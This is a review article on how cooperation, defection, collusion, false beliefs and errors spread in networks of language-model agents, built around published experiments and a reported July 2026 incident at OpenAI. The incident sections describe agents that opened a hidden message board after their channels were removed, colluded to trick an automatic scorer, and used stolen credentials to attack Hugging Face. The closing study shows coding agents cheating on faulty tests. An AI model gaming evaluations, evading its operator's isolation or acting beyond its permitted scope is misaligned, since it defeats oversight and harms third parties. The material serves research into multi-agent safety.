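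Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a fuller system called RepuNet. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini started with no ties and met in pairs. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short verdict on its partner, gave it a score between −1 and 1, and decided whether it wanted to meet that partner again. It could also gossip about the partner to a third agent. The listener could cut its own tie to the agent being discussed, but could not form a tie with one it had never met.

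There were three scenarios. One was the prisoner's dilemma. In another, agents decided whether to join a scheme to save electricity in their community. In the third, an investor handed over money, which doubled, and a trustee either shared the proceeds as agreed or kept more. Ren and colleagues then removed parts of the system. The cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs, were:

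| | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| No reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation from an agent's own encounters accounted for nearly all of the effect, and gossip added two to four points. Gossip may have added so little partly because it was mostly positive (about 90 per cent in the electricity scenario), so agents seldom received warnings about defectors.

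The preprint, *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), reports that ten of the twenty agents were instructed to put their own gain first, "even at the expense of others", and the other ten to be altruistic and cooperative. It also repeats the first scenario with two other models, Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both reached 95 per cent cooperation with the full system, compared with 10 and 25 per cent respectively without it.

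If all agents played equally often, an average cooperation rate of 9 per cent means that even the altruists cooperated at most 18 per cent of the time, and a rate of 93 per cent means that the selfish agents cooperated at least 86 per cent of the time. In the first case, defection had spread to agents instructed to be altruistic, without any agent having to copy a successful defector.

The second calculation is less certain, because Ren and colleagues report that agents with bad reputations became isolated, and isolated agents may have played less. Still, the system seems to have changed how selfish agents behaved as well as whom they met. Each agent also updated a description of its own reputation after every encounter, and a model that regularly writes down how others see it may behave better even if agents cannot cut ties. The tests that removed these self-descriptions also removed agents'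 judgments of others, and no version kept reputations while preventing agents from choosing partners, so it is unknown how much cutting ties contributed.

### Gossip among strangers

In an open market, agents may never meet the same partner twice, in which case they cannot punish a defector by retaliating or cutting ties. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether gossip alone can sustain cooperation. Nine agents, all running on the same model and instructed to maximise their own earnings, played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. No pair met more than once. Agents alternated between giving and receiving, and after each meeting the receiver posted a message about the giver that everyone could read.

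Cooperating can be rational here. A giver loses 1 point now and receives 5 in the next round if its good reputation leads the next giver to cooperate. If a point next round is worth γ points today, cooperating is worthwhile when 5γ ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 0.2. This holds only if the game has no known end. In a known last round, no agent has a reason to give, so no agent has a reason to protect its reputation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

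The percentages of cooperative choices, with γ = 0.99 and no known end, were:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 |

The reasoning models followed the theory closely. When Zhu and colleagues announced the number of rounds, o4-mini cooperated 2 per cent of the time and the other three models they class as reasoning models never did. When they lowered γ to 0.1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o mini did not change its behaviour. An agent that behaves like GPT-4o mini is pleasant to deal with but easy to exploit. A purchasing agent that behaves like DeepSeek will cooperate as long as its reputation is worth something,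 so it may stop when its owner is about to close the account.

Zhu and colleagues also added defectors. In one test, a single agent always defected and never posted anything, and the other agents gave it less after 30 encounters than after 8. In another, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false complaints about the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the pair because they compared the messages with their own experience.

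The prompts helped by reminding agents that messages would stay visible and could affect how others treated them later. When agents could post only a 1 or a 0 instead of sentences, cooperation dropped sharply unless Zhu and colleagues told them which number meant "good".

Because gossip reached everyone in this experiment, the results do not show what happens when it travels only locally. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) varied how far gossip spread, from agents that kept their opinions to themselves, to agents that averaged opinions with those nearby, to a broadcast to the whole population. Reach affected cooperation in both games tested. But these agents were not language models. They learned by trial and error and were rewarded partly for having a good reputation, an incentive that a purchasing agent might lack.

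Agents that nobody has designed to gossip may also do so less, and less critically, than people. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compared posts on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, with posts on a Taiwanese bulletin board used by people. Gossip was between 2.6 and 6 times rarer among the agents, depending on which posts counted. Someone challenged the gossip in 21.3 per cent of the agents' threads that had usable replies, compared with 65.1 per cent of the human ones. The sites differ in language and subject, so the exact figures mean little. Even so, agents that rarely dispute accusations would be poor judges of the false complaints that Zhu and colleagues tested.

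### Repetition, contracts and mediators

Most cooperation between two agents that keep meeting rests on the prospect of the next round. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, measured how much of it survives when partners change. They had six models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, play four social dilemmas against each other under different rules. A score of 0 means that agents earned what universal defection would give them, and 1 means what full cooperation would give them:

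| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round, no further help | 0.07 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A new random partner each round, whose recent record is visible | 0.32 |
| The same, with the records of the partner's past partners too | 0.23 |
| A mediator that agents may let decide for them | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 |

Changing partners cut the score by almost half, even though agents could look up what a new partner had recently done. Adding the records of that partner's earlier partners lowered the score further. In principle these records are useful, because they show whether an agent defected against a cheat or an honest partner. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the extra information became clutter, and that the agents lacked a shared norm for reading it.

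This may be why the agents in Zhu and colleagues' study did so much better with strangers, since their messages carried a judgement as well as a fact. Those agents also had a higher benefit-to-cost ratio, 5 instead of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, and played only with copies of their own model. Agents could not choose whom to meet in either study, so the drop from 0.59 to 0.32 is the effect of reshuffling partners, which also hurt cooperation among people, and not the effect of being free to leave.

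Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record, and they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected. This should worry anyone who runs a marketplace, because a defector that could return under a new name would gain a lot from doing so. Timing may explain part of the difference in cooperation, since in these games no agent had a record in the first round, before anyone had defected.

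Contracts and mediators don't depend on memory. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. Suppose both players sign a contract that makes a lone defector transfer 1.5 to its partner, leaving each with 1.5. Cooperating then earns 2 rather than 1.5 if the partner cooperates, and 1.5 rather than 1 if the partner defects, so it is the better choice either way.

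A mediator can cooperate on behalf of both agents if both let it decide, and defect on behalf of one agent if only that agent does. Agents then risk nothing by handing over the decision. The models had to design the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on the proposals, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. GPT-4o and the small Qwen3 model often failed to hand over the decision even when doing so would have benefited them, which lowered the mediator's average.

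Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept moving to the models that earned most, using the replicator dynamics of classical theory. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, the score fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because the one model that sometimes cooperated died out. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, it rose to 0.99 or above. Repetition helps because it can make cooperation earn more than defection. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Two agents that cooperate until the other defects earn an average of 2 × 5 = 10 each. An agent that defects against such a partner from the start earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 7.

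Copying success can therefore help cooperation even without clusters on a network, if the rules already make defection unprofitable. But the simulation let every model meet every other equally often, and Tewolde and colleagues could not run it for the two rules with changing partners, which most resemble an open market. Contracts also need someone to enforce the payments, and both sides must trust the mediator. Two sellers could use contracts or mediators to fix a price, and Tewolde and colleagues list such collusion among the risks still to test.

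## Tests of how errors, beliefs and conventions spread between agents

Researchers have tracked how errors, beliefs and conventions spread on much larger networks of language-model agents than they have used for cooperation games. These tests give only indirect evidence about defection, because agents in most of them gain nothing by exploiting others. They are still relevant because conditional cooperators, like the agents in these tests, react to what others do rather than what others earn.

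### One contact or several

A contagion is simple if one contact is enough to pass it on. It is complex if agents adopt a behaviour only after several of their contacts have done so. Suppose 20 agents form a ring in which each has ties to the nearest two on either side. Another 20 agents also have four ties each, but at random and without triangles, so two tied agents never share a partner. In both networks, a new behaviour starts with two agents that have a tie to each other:

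| | Ring | Random ties, no triangles |
|---|---|---|
| One contact is enough | Reaches everyone in 5 steps | Reaches everyone in about 3 steps |
| Two contacts are needed | Reaches everyone in 9 steps | Never spreads |

On the ring, the starting agents share a partner on each side. If an agent needs contact with two adopters before it adopts the behaviour, these shared partners adopt it, and it then spreads one place further on each side in every step. Without triangles, each partner of the starting agents has contact with only one adopter, so the behaviour does not spread. If one contact is enough, triangles only slow the spread, because many ties lead back to agents that have already adopted the behaviour.

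Defection could spread as a simple or a complex contagion. It is simple if agents stop cooperating with everyone after one partner defects, and complex if they stop only after several partners defect. A tightly connected group would slow defection in the first case and could help it spread in the second.

### What makes an agent adopt a belief

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how likely a small Qwen model was to accept a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston when told how many of ten peers had accepted it. As that number increased, the probability stayed low at first and then rose steeply, as in complex contagion. For a plausible claim, the model became more likely than not to accept once three expert peers had done so, but it took nine or ten unreliable peers to have the same effect.

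Banerjee and Moghaddas then connected 30 such agents and gave some of them the belief at the start. For claims that could go either way, 67 per cent of the agents ended up holding the belief on a clustered ring, compared with 43 per cent on a random network with the same number of ties. The gap was smaller but in the same direction with a second model (83 against 65 per cent) and a second topic (62 against 48 per cent). They note that clustering has this advantage only when agents hardly ever adopt a belief without reinforcement and nearly always adopt it with reinforcement.

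The standard prompt, however, described the agent as someone who tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do. This is close to telling the agent to behave as complex contagion requires. The experiment therefore shows that clustering has the expected effect on agents that respond to such a threshold of peers, but it does not show that agents with ordinary work instructions respond this way.

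In a further test, some agents held the belief permanently. The researchers raised the share of these agents until everyone believed the claim, then lowered it to zero. The whole population kept the belief, even when the claim was implausible. If defection persisted in the same way, removing the original defectors would not restore cooperation. The experiments on changing partners found that people give up cooperation more easily than they resume it. But a false belief about the weather did these agents no harm, whereas two defectors earn less than two cooperators, so they have a reason to try cooperating again.

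The number of contacts an agent has also affects how it reacts to them. In Baumann and Starnini (2026), *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, 1,000 agents running on a Mistral model decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. An agent shared the post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. An agent with 20 contacts had an even chance of sharing once six or seven of them had, while one with 152 contacts needed 12 to 18. Hubs therefore needed more of their contacts to have shared the post than other agents did, but a smaller proportion.

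With the same model, one post could also spread almost like a simple contagion and another like a complex one. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post about gun ownership, the agent shared it 82 per cent of the time, compared with at most 23 per cent for the other three posts. On a random network with an average of two ties per agent, the gun post reached about 73 per cent of agents from a starting group of 1.6 per cent, while the reach of the other posts increased only gradually as the starting group grew. Posts generally spread more easily on networks with hubs.

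Baumann and Starnini could predict the spread through a whole population from the responses of single agents, as long as they had measured those responses for each number of contacts. A firm could apply the same method to defection by measuring how often its purchasing agent skips a test when one, two or three of its four suppliers have skipped one. But the prediction worked because the agents didn't remember earlier decisions, and an agent that retaliates against particular partners has to remember them.

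### Overturning a convention

Passaro and colleagues ran the largest simulations. In their game, two connected agents each say one of two words, such as "tall" or "short", and score points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five games, which allows 1,365 possible memories. Earlier measurements showed how likely a given language model was to choose each word for each memory, so the researchers could simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents without running the model for every choice. They used four models and 11 pairs of words.

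The agents played in a well-mixed population and on three networks: one with strong hubs, one where agents had nearly equal numbers of ties, and one where every agent had exactly four. With three of the four models, agents agreed on a word fastest when well-mixed and slowest with four ties each, where agreement sometimes took 12 times as long. The network rarely changed which word won, but it did for GPT-4o's choice between "tall" and "short". "Tall" won at least 99.5 per cent of the well-mixed runs, and "short" won at least 94.5 per cent of those with four ties each.

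For one pair of words, agents based on Llama 3.1 never reached agreement when any two agents could be paired, but always did when connected by either of the two networks without strong hubs. This effect vanished when the researchers reshuffled all ties before every game, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners again. The agents never saw each other's scores, so lasting ties can change what a population does even if nobody copies successful neighbours.

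To test how stable a convention is, Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents on one word and added a committed minority that always said the other. They looked for the smallest minority that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives the median over all models and words, along with a calculation of how many of the network's tie ends these agents held (each tie has two):

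| Network | Position of the committed agents | Share of agents needed (%) | Share of tie ends (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hubs | Hubs | 3 | 16 |
| Strong hubs | Random | 16 | 16 |
| Strong hubs | Agents with few ties | 35 | 17 |
| Nearly equal | Hubs | 6 | 13 |
| Nearly equal | Random | 13 | 13 |
| Nearly equal | Agents with few ties | 15 | 13 |

The last column hardly varies within each network. Games took place on randomly chosen ties, so an agent with ten times as many ties played ten times as often. A few committed hubs were as effective as many other agents because they played as many games in total. If hubs played each partner less often, much of their advantage would probably disappear.

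The conventions behind the medians also differed widely. A handful of committed agents could overturn some, while others survived until at least 95 per cent of the population had committed to the new word. In experiments with people, the share needed to overturn a convention was 25 per cent.

Most of the networks were easier to tip than the well-mixed population. With committed agents in random positions, the median share needed was:

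| Model | Preferred word: four ties each (%) | Preferred word: well-mixed (%) | Other word: four ties each (%) | Other word: well-mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2 | 16.6 | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| Phi-4 | 12.8 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 26.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2 | 43.5 | 7.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Here the "preferred word" is the one that usually wins in a well-mixed population, and the figures are the shares of committed agents needed to displace each word. In five of the eight combinations of model and word, the share needed rose steadily across all four networks, from the four-tie network to the well-mixed population. For Llama's preferred word, the order was reversed.

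Passaro and colleagues' equations suggest that networks tip more easily because partners are lasting, though they did not test this. If ties changed before every game, a network with four ties per agent would behave exactly like a well-mixed population. Suppose 12 per cent of agents are committed to the new word. In a well-mixed population, every agent hears it in about 12 per cent of games. With four fixed partners each, about 7 per cent of agents have at least two committed partners, so they hear the new word in at least half of their games. These agents are likely to switch and then put pressure on their other partners. Fixed partners can also keep each other on the old word, which may be what happened with Llama.

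Whether these results apply to defection depends on the game. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has no convention to overturn, because defecting always scores higher. A repeated game can have one. In the repeated game that Tewolde and colleagues used, if an agent's partner cooperates until the other player defects, the agent scores 10 points by doing the same and 7 by always defecting. If the partner always defects, the agent scores 4 points by cooperating until the other player defects and 5 by always defecting. Each agent therefore does best by matching its partner, as in the word game.

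In that situation, a committed minority of defectors could turn a cooperative population to defection, and the agents with the most partners would have the most influence. The payoffs provide some protection, because conditional cooperation earns more than constant defection as long as over a quarter of an agent's partners cooperate conditionally. Agents that react to behaviour without weighing payoffs might stop cooperating much sooner.

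### Errors and the number of ties

Agents need ties to check each other's work, but the same ties can pass on mistakes. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) worked out when a network can allow enough checking without spreading too many mistakes. In their main example, each of 32 agents is right 65 per cent of the time on its own, then takes a majority vote among its own answer and its neighbours' answers. If the answers are independent, an agent needs 16 neighbours for the vote to be right 90 per cent of the time.

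An error, meanwhile, tends to multiply if each agent that holds it passes it on to more than one other. When everyone has k ties, that number is

R = q·τ·k,

where q is the chance that an exposed agent accepts the error and τ is the expected number of exposures along each tie before the sender corrects itself. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, R is 0.04k and stays below 1 for up to 24 ties. Networks with 16 to 24 ties per agent therefore meet both requirements. If q is 2/3, R stays below 1 only up to 12 ties, and no network is both reliable and safe from spreading errors.

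This conflict arises only if extra ties mean extra messages. If every agent has a fixed number of messages to divide among its neighbours, R no longer depends on k. Judging the risk therefore requires knowing how much traffic each tie carries, as well as who can contact whom.

Niu and colleagues also gave 36 invented tasks to six agents running on grok-4.3, one of which started with a false answer. With two, four and five ties per agent, an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours accepted the false answer, which was a third of those who heard it in each case. The experimenters had labelled each source with its reliability, and the agents followed these labels in all 420 decisions. Only two of the six agents could be misled, because their private information was less reliable than a colleague's report.

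The result therefore confirms the arithmetic but is weak evidence of how easily agents mislead each other in practice. It does illustrate how resistant agents can protect others on a sparse network. The false answer eventually reached 20 per cent of the other agents on the ring and 33 per cent on the denser networks, because a resistant agent on the ring could keep the error from reaching an agent that would have believed it.

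The harmful side of this trade-off could apply to defection, since an agent with more trading partners can cheat more of them and influence more of them by example. The beneficial side depends on agents pooling independent answers to a question, so it would apply to traders only if they used their ties to share what they know about who is honest.

### Teams with a faulty member

An agent in a task team can do damage without changing how its colleagues behave, because they build on its work in good faith. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one member of a team produce errors in programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in six existing systems, two for each of three team structures. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, 10.5 per cent in flat teams,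 where all members talk to each other, and 23.7 per cent in chains.

Huang and colleagues credit the hierarchies' advantage to an agent at the top that compares several versions of an answer. They never tested a fault in the agent that gave the final result, which is the most dangerous position in a hierarchy. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) compared errors from the centre and the edge of star-shaped teams. In one system, an error that started with the central agent made every run fail. An error from an outer agent spread to the others only if the central agent adopted it.

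A much larger test with newer models seems to favour flat teams instead. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran 100 tasks more than 29,000 times and deliberately lost, delayed or altered messages between agents. Flat teams completed 53.0 per cent of their tasks under these faults, compared with 3.3 per cent for chains and 3.2 per cent for hierarchies.

The two studies use the same labels for different structures. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the hierarchy had a supervisor and only one worker, so the supervisor had no second answer to compare. Their flat team was a chain with an added direct line from the worker to the agent that made the final decision. When a message containing the worker's evidence was lost in the chain, a copy still reached that agent by the direct line, and success was 66.5 percentage points higher than in a plain chain. When a message was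 lost before the worker had produced its evidence, the direct line made almost no difference.

Both studies suggest that a team copes better if the deciding agent has another source to fall back on. Feedback can also help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which teams with feedback loops neutralised over 40 per cent of the faults that made a linear pipeline collapse.

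Structure also mattered more here than the choice of model, because even a better model can't use evidence that never reaches it. In comparable runs, switching to the flat structure turned 19 to 27 per cent of failures into successes, while switching to another model did so for at most 4.5 per cent. In most of the cooperation games, the choice of model mattered more than structure.

For defection, it is crucial which agent gives the second answer. The direct line in the flat team carried the same worker's evidence, so it would not protect against a worker that had skipped its tests and reported that all was well. The hierarchies that Huang and colleagues tested could compare answers from different agents, which should also help against a dishonest one. However, a defector might behave well whenever it expects a check, unlike a faulty agent, which keeps making errors regardless of the consequences.

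### Groups that collude

Collusion comes closer to defection because the colluding agents pursue their own goal at the expense of their team or its operator, as in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied collusion in teams of agents that scheduled meetings, divided up software tasks or ran a simulated hospital system. In one test, two ordinary agents got a private channel with no suggestion that they misuse it. With 11 of 19 models, the pair did better relative to its colleagues than in runs without the channel. Chance would produce nine or ten such cases, so this is weak evidence that a private channel leads to collusion. When the prompt told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, it gained an advantage with 15 models.

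In the hospital setting, colluding groups achieved their aims more reliably if they included the agent that controlled shared supplies. A map of ties between agents might not reveal such an agent, since its power comes from what it controls rather than how many others it talks to.

Nakamura and colleagues also had several agents repeat the same false claim about a colleague on six types of network. On most of them, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, without the sudden jump that a threshold would produce. The claim affected the agents' overall results as a team less than it affected their beliefs. A well-placed lie may therefore do little damage, and measuring how far a message spreads can overstate the harm.

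Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, compared colluding groups with and without a leader. They placed 100 colluding agents among 900 ordinary ones in simulations of a social network and an online marketplace. Either a leader gave the colluding agents their tasks, or they observed each other and made their own decisions. The leaderless groups did more harm in both settings. Their false posts attracted more likes and reposts, and their dishonest sellers made more sales and higher profits.

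Ren and colleagues think this happened because agents without a leader tried a wider range of things, while a leader's instructions made them behave alike. The agents ran mainly on a small, seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the leader may have been a poor planner, and a stronger model could make central organisation more effective.

The marketplace is the only one of these settings where agents profited by exploiting strangers. But the prompts determined from the start which agents were honest, and honest sellers had no option to join the fraud. The experiment therefore measured how much a fixed group of defectors can harm buyers and competitors, not whether the group's success would lead others to defect. It also suggests that removing a central agent would not be enough to stop such a group, since the more harmful version had no central agent.

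## Observed behaviour in large agent populations

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and within three days hundreds of them were attacking another company. No experimenter had arranged their network or told some of them to misbehave. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. Much of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

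### From isolated agents to a shared board

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. Each agent had its own closed environment, so the intended network had no ties. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, because the specified flaw gives an attacker no way in.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded that its task was impossible discovered that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Part of this growth came from OpenAI launching further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Any agent that found this message board could read what the others had posted, so the information network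 went from no ties to nearly all possible ones.

Most of the agents worked together to trick the automatic scorer into passing them on tasks they could not solve. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where agents hoped to find information about how the scorer worked. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and another posted the method on the board. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. In all, about 700 agents joined.

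### Coordinators and volunteers

About ten hours after the first message, the board's founder handed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. This successor became a hub, sending hundreds of assignments. Its share of all assignments on the board was roughly a fifth on 9 July and about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

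Other agents directed the attack on Hugging Face. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including the most important coordinators, and activity fell sharply. We can infer little from this drop about what removing only the coordinators would have done, because many ordinary agents stopped too and those that remained had found little of use at Hugging Face.

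The agents also developed rules for working together, such as asking others to hold off or letting them veto a plan. These rules worked unevenly. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then went ahead when none replied.

Some agents cooperated at the expense of their own task. Several of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that performed them, and the results would help only other agents. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressed these agents hard. In donation-game terms, many volunteers faced a very high benefit-to-cost ratio, because an agent that believed the scorer would fail it anyway had almost nothing to lose, while its findings might help hundreds of others. One such agent wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero" and that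 sacrifice was therefore rational. But it still had a very large budget, and it agreed only after other agents urged it to. Another volunteer dropped its experiment because the risk to its task seemed too high.

METR noticed no agents trying to free-ride on the work of others, and found few explicit trades of favours. These agents therefore cooperated with one another but defected against OpenAI, which expected honest attempts at the tasks. Much of the cooperation may come from training. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had trained the main model involved to work with other agents, among other skills.

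### Reasons for joining, and refusals

To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had an AI model sort the written reasoning of the 100 agents that started during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
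| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the target of its own task | 25 |
| Help peers or return favours | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check this sorting in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for most of their analysis, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The pattern is still informative. The most common reasons concern the scorer and the tasks, and an agent could have had them without seeing the board. Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment. But an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it, such as the impression that an attack was acceptable because so many others were taking part. One agent did write this down, acknowledging that the attack was out of scope and then adding "task impossible, peers doing it".

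Many agents recognised that they were breaking the rules, and a few held back. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and first asked for consent on the board. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent complied. Restraint could therefore spread through the board as well as misconduct, although restraint rarely did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.

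### Spread or shared motives

Over 90 per cent of a population can take up a behaviour within hours without contagion, if its members respond separately to the same conditions. These agents had a lot in common. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on a single internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their tasks were also similar. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part.

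The board's history also suggests that the agents shared motives. Agents had already used improvised boards during training in May. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service the agents had used, which erased their messages. Within two days, agents had set up two new boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. So many copies of a model with the same disposition can recreate a channel after the operator removes it.

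That disposition may be the result of earlier spread. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, and that the main model had trained while the earlier board existed. When one agent's behaviour earns reward, training changes the model that all later agents run on, so a behaviour can reach agents that never exchange a message.

Shared motives alone can't explain the timing. The agents had the same model and the same kinds of task on the evening of 10 July as on the following morning, but most of them joined only after the new method appeared on the board. The message may have given hundreds of agents the means to do what they already wanted, or agents may have joined because they saw others joining. Agents would have copied a decision to break the rules only in the second case, and the two cases call for different remedies.

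Agents' written reasoning can sometimes show whether they copied a behaviour or invented it independently. METR traced how agents came to set up personal mailboxes on the board. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently came up with the idea independently because the board had become too crowded. A further mailbox appeared eight hours after that, and within minutes an agent inspected it and wrote that it would adopt the convention. A chart of mailboxes over time would probably have looked like a single convention spreading steadily. The board's founder, by contrast, apparently believed mistakenly that the agents answering its messages had all discovered the channel independently.

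The incident offers no comparison that could settle how the network affected the spread of defection. The transcripts cover only agents that had used the board, so they don't show what the tens of thousands of others did. Well-connected agents also can't be compared with isolated ones, because every agent on the board could read the same messages.

A proper test would give copies of one model the same impossible tasks and budgets, and randomly choose which copies could read the board. Another randomly chosen group would receive the technical findings without any sign that other agents were using them. If that group attacked as often as the agents that saw the whole board, access to the technical findings would explain the attack, rather than the example of other agents. Outsiders can't run this test on the original model, which OpenAI has deactivated.

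Agents sometimes break the rules without such a board. On 13 May, an agent in training used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a file it was missing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions by agents in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. This 8 per cent is not a baseline for the OpenAI case, because most of the actions came from a different model and the institute had given its agents open internet access.

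### A controlled version of the problem

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) made the missing comparison using coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It could report the fault, submit correct code that failed the test, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. The setting resembles the impossible tasks at OpenAI, though on a much smaller scale.

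Shared circumstances led many agents to cheat even when they had nobody to copy. Among these agents, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. Cheating became more common when the record of teammates' work contained one accepted cheat instead of none, rising from 44 to 96 per cent with one OpenAI model, from 9 to 86 per cent with a second and from 17 to 58 per cent with a third. For the first model, shared circumstances account for 44 percentage points and exposure to the cheat for another 52. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

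These agents were more likely to copy behaviour that had succeeded, as the classical models assume, but they also copied behaviour that had failed. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated. Publicly reporting a defector who has been caught may therefore teach other agents how to defect.

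Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without a label showing whether it had passed. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating among the others rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when nobody posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This gap probably overstates the influence of neighbours, because an agent that cheats first and then leads a neighbour to cheat is also counted as having a cheating neighbour.

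Some of the cheating must also have started away from the planted agent, since 11 per cent of a network is more than 20 agents and the planted agent had only six neighbours. Seeing honest work fail is one likely cause. In a separate experiment, none of the agents with an empty record cheated, but 14 per cent cheated after seeing six teammates submit honest code that failed. Ties can therefore spread the motive for breaking a rule even when no neighbour has broken it. The agents at OpenAI likewise told each other that their tasks were impossible.

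Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents in random networks and 26 per cent in clustered ones, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference. Warnings had a clearer effect, as cheating after three rounds was 12 per cent rather than 30 when the planted honest agents pointed out the faulty test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

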